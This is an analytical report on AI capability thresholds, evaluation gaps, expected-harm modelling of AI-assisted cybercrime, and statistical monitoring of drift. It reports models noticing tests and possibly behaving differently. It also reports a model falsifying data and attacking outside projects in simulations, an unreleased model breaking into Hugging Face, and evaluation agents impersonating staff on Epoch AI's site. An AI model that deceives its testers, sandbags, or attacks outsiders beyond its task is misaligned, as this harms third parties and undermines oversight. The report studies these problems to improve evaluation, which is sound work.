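Some models write in their reasoning that they think someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. These figures include only cases where the model wrote that it suspected a test.

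Recognising a capability test matters only if the model then deliberately does worse, which would make it look less dangerous. Anthropic found no case of this when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. Recognition is a bigger problem in tests of conduct, where testers want to know what a model would do when nobody is checking. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised tests and Apollo had little time.

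OpenAI checked whether test recognition could explain a different improvement. When both models continued more than 54,000 real coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol. After OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced awareness of a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain the result, but the models might also have recognised tests without voicing it, which could.

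A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated security exercises where the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. It often considered that the setting might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the setting is simulated, these runs overstate how likely it is to attack outside a test. AISI doesn't yet know whether this is the case, and notes that models from other developers have wrongly called real settings simulated before taking actions outside their scope.

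### Tools and learning that the tested model lacked

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends assessing an AI system as a whole, including its tools and interfaces. A model tested with fewer tools than its users have will look less dangerous than it is. For example, Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into attacks. OpenAI ran the test without an internet connection, partly to stop models from cheating or escaping the test environment. An attacker's copy of Astra might have internet access and time to install more software.

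Products also change after the assessment. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the model's system card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Tests of short tasks may reveal little about agents that run continuously. Tests can also overstate what ordinary users can do with a model, because AISI and others often switch off safeguards that would block those users.

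A model that kept learning from its users would be even harder to test. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns about attack techniques from security researchers who use it legitimately. It might also learn to refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal usually have good reasons. After six months, the original test results would no longer describe the model. In January, Oxford AIGI considered this a future problem because frontier models weren't yet learning this way at scale.

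### The Astra decision

"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence. When OpenAI used the phrase about Astra on 7 August, it meant that a few days of test results and expert opinion weren't enough to show that the model fell short of Critical. The phrase could also become true of an unchanged model if the test used to place it below the threshold turned out to be unreliable. To conclude that a model has reached a threshold, a developer needs positive evidence, ideally from watching it do what the threshold describes.

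OpenAI adopted tighter controls in August, including stronger protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), based only on the weaker finding. By 1 September it had also collected positive evidence. Besides the browser attack, Astra took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The supervising experts could stop the model for safety reasons but weren't allowed to give it ideas. When OpenAI announced its verdict, it planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

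An outside test only partly supported the finding. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class. One route to Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has described two successes of its own. The other route requires a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Astra's 11 completed runs on Zero Energy are good evidence for that, though AISI published them three months after the release. OpenAI probably classified Astra correctly, but the evidence was weaker in September than it is now.

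The two findings also differ in how easily later evidence can overturn them. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, a better test might later show that it hasn't. OpenAI says this may happen with its precautionary High rating in biology. But a later test can't overturn a finding based on a working attack on a hardened browser.

### Two indicators of one danger

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, because of the model's hacking ability, initially limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on the model's ability to find flaws and build exploits for them, two skills that most attacks need.

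Exploitation had clearly improved. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measuring this skill, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos. Many of the benchmarks were also close to saturated, and the gap was visible on newer, harder ones.

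Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded. The count exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, so organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that its practical advance over earlier models was unclear, apart from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

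The two indicators can give different results and both be accurate. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, better exploitation alone could greatly increase the danger. For example, an attacker who finds a flaw in 80% of targets and can exploit 10% of those flaws succeeds against 8% of targets. If he can exploit 50%, he succeeds against 40%, though he is no better at finding flaws. A developer that averaged the two indicators would underestimate the change.

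Neither indicator showed what Mythos could do against a well-defended organisation. Quinn reported on the news site Digit that AISI's own tests couldn't determine this.

### Precaution in place of measurement

Exact measurement may matter less if a developer applies strict safeguards whenever it is unsure. Anthropic's experience with biology supports this up to a point. In May 2025, the company activated its stricter safeguards without establishing whether its models had definitely crossed the threshold, and it considers the cost reasonable.

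But restrictions meant to stop attackers can also slow legitimate users, including people who repair security flaws. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, and expects its filters to keep blocking some harmless requests. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may interrupt legitimate security work and tasks unrelated to security.

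Treating every model as over the threshold amounts to setting the cut-off probability t at zero and accepting any number of false alarms. That may be sensible when a false alarm blocks some requests, but it is much harder to defend when a false alarm halts development. A developer that assumes every model is High also still has to find out which ones reach the next threshold, Critical.

At the highest thresholds, a single company may be unable to take the necessary precautions alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help. To get that help, a developer has to convince a government that the danger is real, and a saturated test provides little evidence of this.

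## How can the risk change when the model has not?

Even a perfect capability test would miss some changes in risk, because the harm a model causes also depends on who uses it, what they attack and how good the defences are. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves.

### The expected-harm calculation

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine these factors in one calculation for cyberattacks and biological weapons. (For AI research, they use the speed of progress instead.) They divide misuse into routes of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, and multiply three numbers for each route:

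expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this for a world with the AI model and for a world without AI, then add up the differences across all routes. A release multiplier, s, scales the result according to how openly the developer releases the model:

added harm = sum over routes of s × (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success, and h is the harm per success. The label 1 marks the world with AI, and 0 marks the world without it.

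For password phishing, Anterola and colleagues assume that criminals without AI make 80 million attempts a year, that 10% succeed, and that each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra ones succeed, which produces 1.92 million more successes and $19.2 billion of added harm. This figure leaves out any increase in the success rate of the original 80 million attempts. If that rate also rose to 12%, it would add another $16 billion.

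Anterola and colleagues state that their cyber parameters are illustrative priors, or starting guesses, and warn against basing release decisions on them. Their starting total of $500 billion of cybercrime a year without AI comes from an outside estimate, but its plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then chose the number of attempts, success rates and losses for ten routes to match that total.

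For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the guesses give these results:

| Release | Multiplier for the least skilled attackers | Multiplier for state attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download the model) | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
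| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the developer only | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Each multiplier is the product of four factors, plus an allowance for leaks. The factors are the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, and how often they escape detection. Vetting gives such uneven multipliers because Anterola and colleagues assume that about 1% of the least skilled attackers would pass identity checks, whereas nearly all state attackers could pose as legitimate customers.

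In this risk model, the form of release affects estimated harm far more than whether the model can pass the hardest capability test. Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A publicly available model that completed none would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly by helping with phishing, email fraud and simple malware. Mythos Preview's ability to complete the attack raises that figure by 36%, while restricting the model to vetted customers cuts it more than 200-fold. The exact ratios depend on guesses in the risk model. A developer can change the form of release overnight without retesting the model.

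### One model at three levels of risk

Suppose that nobody could attempt a certain attack without AI, but that with it, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is then $10 million a year.

Attempts then double to 2,000, and better tools raise the success rate to 1.5%. The expected harm from the same model rises to $30 million. If defenders later cut the success rate to 0.5%, the expected harm returns to $10 million, even though criminals still make twice as many attempts as at the start.

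No capability test would detect any of this, because the model would get the same score throughout. Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model similarly did its original task about as well after the hospital applied it to far more patients.

### Cheaper capability

Price mainly affects the number of attempts. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. If computing cost is a criminal's only limit, a 13-fold fall lets him make 13 times as many attempts for the same money.

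The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, a threshold will become miscalibrated fastest soon after the first model crosses it. But the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and hacking may have become cheaper at a different rate. Criminals also have costs that AI may not reduce as much, such as the cost of laundering the money.

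Lower prices can also raise the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on the simulated company network in which models did up to 59% better with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) than with 10 million. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, so the same model is more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can afford more computing time.

The price of any one model may barely change, though. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared 21,024 posted prices and found that the same models became only about 10% cheaper a year, while prices adjusted for quality fell by about 52%. Most of the saving therefore comes from newer models that offer the same ability for less. Price matters more for a threshold than for a single product because a threshold describes a level of ability, which becomes cheaper whoever supplies it. *AI’s ‘middle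 class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports growing concern among researchers about these cheaper models.

Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens. This finding and the 13-fold estimate can both be true. A buyer who always moves to the newest reasoning model may save nothing, but one who needs only a fixed level of ability, as a criminal repeating a familiar attack probably does, can choose the cheapest model that has it.

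### Wider access and open weights

Developers often widen access after a cautious start, by admitting more customers or loosening the filters that block dangerous requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If the newly allowed requests are all harmless, legitimate users benefit and the expected harm stays the same, but it rises if a few of them help attackers. Anthropic changed the model at the same time, but a developer could also loosen the filters on an unchanged model. A test run without filters would then give the same score before and after.

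Open weights raise the risk further and permanently. Once people have downloaded a model, they can copy it, retrain it, remove its safety training and build it into attack tools, and the developer can't take it back. Anterola and colleagues give open weights a multiplier of 2 for these reasons, though the number isn't based on any measurement.

Restricting its own model doesn't protect a developer from this. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. That finding is based on general measures of performance, and dangerous skills may take longer to spread. But if they spread at the same rate, vetting customers would delay wider access to them by only about a year. In the illustrative risk model, the added harm from that level of ability would then rise from $0.32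 billion to $135.8 billion a year, even though the developer's model and vetting had not changed.

### Use inside the developer

The multiplier of about zero for internal use is probably too low. Anterola and colleagues' calculation is about people who use AI to cause harm, so it includes misuse by staff, break-ins and theft of the model. It doesn't include a model that attacks outsiders by itself during a test, as OpenAI's unreleased model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

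A smaller case followed in October. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes three events in which agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's live site and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. Neither case shows how often harm occurs, but both show that outsiders can be exposed before any public release. That exposure may grow as developers run more agents internally. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

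### Agents, tools and practised attackers

An attacker can improve an old model by giving it better tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself understates the risk. The technical point is sound, although Booz Allen has some interest in raising alarm, as a consultancy whose report urges the US to build up AI offence and defence.

Agents could also let attackers make more attempts than human labour allows. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 2% to 20% to existing attacks, depending on the route, but warn that a single attacker with autonomous agents might launch orders of magnitude more. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones. Nobody knows how much demand there will be for that many agents. If criminals ran one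 in ten thousand of the frontier agents, that would be 3,000 to 17,000 agents running around the clock.

Some evidence suggests that attackers are learning to hand more of the work to AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 27 reported attacks involving AI in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 2024 attacks, 13 of the 2025 attacks (16%) and 79 of the 2026 attacks (45%). Part of the increase could come from closer attention, since the database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, and journalists may prefer stories about autonomous AI. The database also mixes attacks using older and newer models, so it can't show how much of the increase came from attackers' practice and how much from better AI.

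THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research released around the Black Hat security conference, which found that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks but has not replaced existing methods. That fits a rise in attempts better than a rise in the harm per successful attack, which Anterola and colleagues hold fixed. The average harm could even fall while the total rises, if AI makes it worth attacking small firms that criminals used to ignore and that have less to lose.

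### What defenders do

Defenders can use the same models to lower an attack's chance of success. After Project Glasswing began, the number of serious flaws that organisations disclosed rose sharply. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports about 1,300 at notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

But users still have to install the patch after a flaw is disclosed. Until they do, attackers have a public description of the flaw and AI models that are good at exploiting known flaws. More disclosures should lower the risk for organisations that patch quickly, but may temporarily raise it for those that don't. The experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think established security measures can largely control the threat, but that depends on organisations using them.

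Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero, which makes their total too high. They estimate that if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from lower-skilled crime, the total for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to about $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, mostly from skilled criminals who take over or steal data from large organisations.

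Victim surveys roughly measure the combined effect of all these forces. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, which uses polls run for Epoch AI in June and September 2026, found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Defence may have improved enough to offset an increase in attacks, or neither may have changed much. The polls cover three months and ask individuals, so they would probably miss a rise in attacks on companies and could easily miss one rare, very costly attack.

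### Capability wording and harm wording

These changes affect thresholds based on added harm differently from thresholds based on capability. In the invented example, a threshold of $20 million in added harm would be met when expected harm rose to $30 million, but no longer met when defenders brought it back to $10 million. Whether the model met a threshold based on what it could do would stay the same throughout.

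The main advantage of capability wording is that people can test it. A developer can run the test before release and an outside laboratory can repeat it, without either knowing how many criminals there are. The developer also can't avoid the threshold by making optimistic assumptions about defence. Anterola and colleagues propose a capability trigger for cyberattacks, although they use expected harm to explain why it matters. Stricter safeguards would apply once a model completed the whole simulated attack on a company network at least some of the time, with a budget of 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both have. Anterola and colleagues argue that this trigger would stand even if all their dollar figures changed.

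A test with a fixed token budget doesn't account for falling token prices. Once attackers can afford a billion tokens, a model that fails the test at 100 million may succeed for them, and the trigger will come too late. Raising the test's budget as prices fall would correct this, but someone has to track prices.

A threshold worded in terms of harm takes context into account. It lets a developer judge a model too dangerous to release openly but acceptable for vetted customers, and relax restrictions when defences improve. It can also cover a weak model that does a great deal of damage because it is cheap and widely available. In the illustrative figures, low-skilled crime accounts for 73% of the added harm at Mythos Preview's level, and a threshold based on zero-day exploits would miss nearly all of that. Google's harm threshold would probably miss much of it too, because it counts only "high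 impact" attacks.

A developer has to estimate things it neither controls nor sees, both before and after release. Its model could cross a harm threshold because of what criminals did with other tools, or because hospitals were slow to install patches.

The baseline for measuring risk can also change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's threshold of "material uplift" beyond what other public research or tools provide. The developer measures this uplift by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. As the public tools available to the group without the model improve, the measured uplift shrinks, even if the model is just as useful to attackers as before.

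A moving baseline can hide a rise in total harm. Suppose harm is $10 million a year without AI, and one company's model raises it to $30 million. A second company then releases an equally capable model. The second model adds $20 million of harm compared with a world without AI, but it may add nothing compared with a world that already has the first model. A threshold that uses the later baseline would let the second company release its model without safeguards, and the first company could then argue that its own safeguards no longer achieve anything.

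### Governing by uncertain estimates

Critics of harm thresholds argue that the estimates are too uncertain to govern by, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives them plenty of support. Anterola and colleagues estimated in two ways how often a model like Mythos Preview would complete a full attack on a large organisation. The first estimate, from a simulated network, was 60%. The second was 8.4%, which they got by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, mostly taken from an earlier study of ransomware. The researchers use the higher figure and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

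Better data may be hard to get. According to Jackson and colleagues, estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and incident reports often don't record what the AI contributed. As criminals come to use AI routinely, there will also be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

Anterola and colleagues reply that some conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. They compare their results with $1 billion a year, a figure borrowed from Californian law. Even if cybercrime without AI costs only $100 billion a year, the bottom of the range, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $13.6 billion in harm. In this check they vary only the baseline, not the guesses about how many attacks AI adds. But those guesses would have to be nearly 14 times too high for the added harm to fall below $1 billion at the bottom of the range, and 68 times too high at the central estimate.

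The conclusion about vetted customers is much less secure. The $0.32 billion estimate would pass $1 billion if the multipliers were slightly more than three times too low. The $1 billion threshold is also hard to compare with this estimate, because the law applies it to damage from a single incident, while most of the estimated total comes from many small crimes. The calculation can therefore support the claim that open access adds a lot of harm, but not that it will cause a catastrophe.

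Capability thresholds also depend on these guesses. Anyone who decides that a certain hacking skill calls for strict safeguards has assumed something about how many people would use it and how much damage they would do. Writing the assumptions down lets others dispute them, and Jackson and colleagues think building a risk model is useful for this reason even before it yields reliable numbers.

Risk is harder to estimate in biology than in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues concede that the evidence in biology is "too thin to support a quantitative floor", meaning a numerical minimum threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how likely a complete attack is to succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can refine their estimates, but they can't use incident data to correct bad ones, as they can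 in cybersecurity.

They reply that the failure to produce a number is a "framework diagnosis", because it shows which evidence is missing. An attack has several stages, all of which must succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that planning succeeds 50% of the time and two practical stages succeed 10% of the time each. The whole attack then succeeds 0.5% of the time. An AI model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 1%, while one that doubled the chance of success at both practical stages would raise it to 2%. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, so developers lack estimates for the stages that matter most. They also lack a single test that covers the whole process, still has room for higher scores and has been validated by more than one organisation.

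This is a good answer to the charge that the method is useless, and it gives researchers a clear list of what to measure. But it doesn't help a developer decide whether a biological threshold written in 2025 now triggers too late. Until the missing estimates exist, developers will have to define biological thresholds by capability and ask experts whether equipment, services or access to materials have changed enough to make the same capability more dangerous.

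## How can a monitor tell lost calibration from noise?

A developer can compare blocked requests, safeguard failures and test scores with what it expected because they arrive often enough, whereas it cannot count biological attacks that have not happened. These comparisons are noisy. If a hospital expects ten deaths a month and its true risk never changes, the monthly count will still fall below 5 or above 15 about once a year. A monitor therefore has to decide how much of a deviation to attribute to chance.

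### Ratios by month or quarter

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio for each period. With ten expected events, chance can easily move the ratio anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, but with 100 it usually stays between 0.8 and 1.2. A long run of ratios on one side of 1 is stronger evidence of lost calibration than any single ratio. In the Dutch heart-surgery study, every quarterly ratio for EuroSCORE II was below 1 for seven years, which chance can't plausibly explain.

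Checking calibration more often produces more false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that testing daily at the usual 5% significance level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. If each check uses fresh data, daily checks produce about 18 false alarms a year, and even monthly checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Tracking several measures at once adds more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* calls the result alarm fatigue, in which staff receive so many alerts that they stop responding.

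### A calibration curve that moves with each case

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a monitoring system by Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues that compares predictions with outcomes as each outcome arrives. The system keeps a running version of the calibration equation given earlier, with its level a and slope b. In its basic form, the method adjusts both after every patient:

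new a = old a + step × (y − p)

new b = old b + step × (y − p) × ln(q / (1 − q))

The outcome y is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not, q is the score's estimate, and p is the risk that the current curve gives for that estimate. Suppose the curve initially agrees with the score and the step is 0.01. For a patient with an estimated risk of 20%, a rises by 0.008 if the event occurs and falls by 0.002 if it doesn't. If one in five such patients has the event, one rise cancels four falls and the curve stays where it is, but if two in five do, the curve moves up.

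The system then measures the gap between each new estimate and the current curve. It keeps a window of these errors and splits it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and passes on the recent cases to update the score. This method is called adaptive windowing (ADWIN).

The system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the windows it selected consisted mostly of cases from after the drift began. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) later applied it to ten years of surgery in US veterans' hospitals, monitoring separate models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. Over about 1.57 million operations, its alarms led to two recalibrations of the death model, six of the readmission model and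 four of the pneumonia model. The readmission and pneumonia models were each recalibrated twice in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery.

The length of a fixed monitoring window must be set in advance. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) explains that small windows react faster but are less steady than large ones. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of Covid-19 patients in New York, used a window of 2,000 patients and moved it forward 500 at a time. An adaptive window instead grows while errors are stable and shrinks when they change.

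### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses that would look harmless one at a time. Each month it applies this rule:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + observed − expected − allowance)

The allowance is a small excess that the chart leaves out of its sum. Suppose a developer expects 10 incidents a month, sets the allowance at 1 and raises an alarm when the sum passes 8.

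| Month | Observed incidents | Observed − expected − allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 9 |

The alarm sounds in month four, although no single month's count is very unusual. The worst month had 15 incidents, and chance alone would produce that many or more about one time in twelve.

The sum can't go below zero. Surgeons sometimes use a simpler chart that adds up observed minus expected events without this floor, but a good run on that chart can hide a later bad one, as Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation*. Surgeons still find the simpler chart easier to read, because its height is a number of patients. Cordier and colleagues therefore draw the simpler chart, run a cumulative sum with the floor in the background,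 and colour the stretches it flags. They tested this on about 11,000 operations by 45 surgeons, with alarms set to catch a doubling or halving of complications.

### False alarms against delay

Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but slows detection. The table shows approximate averages for the chart above, assuming incidents occur independently.

| Alarm limit | Time between false alarms | Delay if the true rate rises to 14 a month |
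|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 2 months |
| 8 | 3 years | 3.5 months |
| 15 | 15 years | 6 months |

Moving the limit from 8 to 15 makes false alarms five times rarer but adds about two and a half months of delay. That trade-off may suit a hospital watching a slow trend, but it would be a bad one for a developer whose model might be helping attackers in the meantime. Choosing the allowance involves a similar trade-off. The usual rule, given in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025), is to set it at half the smallest change worth catching quickly, so an allowance of 1 suits a rise of 2 incidents a month.

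Franck and colleagues also built a version for individual predictions. For each case, it adds the logarithm of how many times likelier the outcome would be if the score were wrong in a specified way. If the score gives a 20% risk and the specified fault is that the true odds are double, the true risk would be 33%. An event would then add ln(0.333/0.2), or 0.51, and a case with no event would subtract 0.18. In simulations with the limit set for a false alarm about every 200 steps, false alarms came 205 to 234 steps apart on average. When the researchers doubled or halved the odds or the slope, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 14 to 43 steps.

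The next test monitored a program that sorts pictures into vehicles and animals and had been trained without any pictures of birds or planes. The chart raised no alarm over 8,000 pictures of other subjects, but raised one after 47 pictures of birds and planes. It used only predictions and outcomes, so an outsider could run one without access to the model's internals.

These results depend on suitable settings. Farran compared eight detectors on artificial data in 10,000 runs, each with 2,500 stable cases followed by 2,500 drifting ones. The share of runs with a false alarm ranged from 0.9% for ADWIN to 99.6% for the Page-Hinkley test. Franck and colleagues note that Page-Hinkley is mathematically equivalent to a cumulative sum, so the method itself probably didn't cause the high rate. Farran left the established detectors at their software's default settings, and an alarm limit that ignores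 how much the data normally vary can be far too low. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that no single fixed alarm threshold is best in all conditions.

Farran's detector limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, however long it runs. In the tests, 3.8% of runs had a false alarm. The detector needed an average of 77 cases to detect an abrupt change, while ADWIN needed 27. When the drift began in only part of the data, the averages were 1,919 and 115. Because the detector looks for a change in calibration in either direction, it can raise an alarm when a score's calibration improves, and it can't detect a score that has been wrong by the same amount from the start.

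Every chart of counts also needs an up-to-date expected count. If a developer's users double, 20 incidents a month may be normal. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* simulated charts designed to give a false alarm every 400 cases. In one setting, a chart that ignored differences in risk between cases gave a false alarm about every 267 cases. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, tried more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart-surgery data and found that a chart's false alarms depend heavily on the mix of patients.

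### How many events a monitor needs

Medical statisticians commonly ask for at least 100 events, and preferably 200, before they treat a validation of a risk score as informative. With 100 expected events, chance can move the observed-to-expected ratio by about 20% either way, and with 200 by about 14%. *Calibration* likewise warns that calibration curves need large samples.

At ten incidents a month, a developer would need 10 to 20 months to reach that number. A developer that confirms three serious cases a year would need about 33 years to reach even one hundred. The cumulative-sum chart in the example raised its alarm after only 52 incidents. The alarm shows that the rate has probably risen, but the size of the rise remains very uncertain, so the chart can't replace a validation.

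### What an average can hide

An overall ratio can look normal even when a score fails for a small group. Women had about 9% of the operations in the veterans' study, and they had fewer complications than men to begin with. If a score was right for men but women had twice as many complications as it predicted, the overall ratio would be at most about 1.09, which most monitors would treat as noise.

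Davis and colleagues looked for such differences in the three surgery models, using 1,739,666 operations from 2013 to 2023. They found that performance can diverge between groups, and that recalibrating for everyone doesn't reliably close the gap. In the pneumonia model, accuracy at the chosen cut-off fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups, but the gap remained.

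The differences between men and women were less consistent. All three models were initially more accurate for women, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, and those gaps grew. Recalibration brought the gap for readmission back to near its original size, slowed the growth of the gap for deaths, and made no clear difference to the gap for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's calibration became more equal between the sexes, but only because its estimates for men got worse. A monitor that tracked only the gap in calibration would have recorded this as an improvement.

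The study was exploratory, and Davis and colleagues tested many trends without fully correcting for multiple tests, though they used a stricter significance level than usual. It still gives a good reason to check groups separately, but this is difficult because each group has fewer events than the whole. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, report that methods for finding or correcting badly calibrated groups typically need at least tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. They test only whether any such group exists, which is easier. They train a second model to predict where the score will be wrong, sort new cases from the largest predicted error to the smallest, and run a cumulative sum down the list. An early peak suggests that the score fails badly for a small group.

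### A proposal for AI records

Four kinds of record may be frequent enough for AI developers to apply these methods. Noise is a minor problem for the largest of them. If a developer blocks 10,000 requests a month, chance would move that count by only about 2% either way. Changes in how people detect and report events could easily move it much more.

| Record | Why it might rise with no more danger | Why it might fall with no less danger |
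|---|---|---|
| Blocked misuse attempts | A stricter filter, or more users | A looser filter, or attackers who have learned to avoid it |
| Confirmed misuse cases | More investigators, or more press attention | Fewer investigators, or attackers who hide better |
| Safeguard failures | A reward that attracts more testers | Testers who lose interest, or attackers who keep working methods secret |
| Gaps between predicted and actual test scores | Leaked questions | A developer that forecasts only the tests it finds easy to predict |

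Although blocked attempts are the easiest to count, they are the hardest to interpret because the count also depends on the filter. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which blocked far fewer requests, a chart of blocked attempts would have shown a steep fall even if attackers had changed nothing. One remedy is to keep running the old filter on the same traffic for a month after a new one takes over, without letting the old one block anything. The difference between the two filters' counts shows how much of the change came from switching filters. The developer should also divide the count by the total number of requests, so that growth in ordinary use doesn't trigger the alarm.

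Confirmed cases are better evidence of harm, but their number depends on how hard investigators look. Confirmation also takes time. If it takes three months, the latest three months will always look safer than they were. Counting cases by the date of the attack, and waiting before judging recent months, would reduce this error. Recording investigators' hours would show whether cases rose because investigators worked more.

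A developer could track safeguard failures with constant testing effort by sending its model the same number of forbidden requests every month, drawn from a private collection. At Astra's failure rate of 8.5% in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, 1,000 requests would produce about 85 failures a month, enough to pass the 100-event minimum in two months. If the failure rate didn't change, the monthly count would usually fall between about 67 and 103. Testers would have to add new attacks as real attackers invent them, and report results for old and new attacks separately, since a model that resists last year's attacks may fail against this year's. They could also chart each language or type of attack separately, for the same reason that hospitals should check groups of patients.

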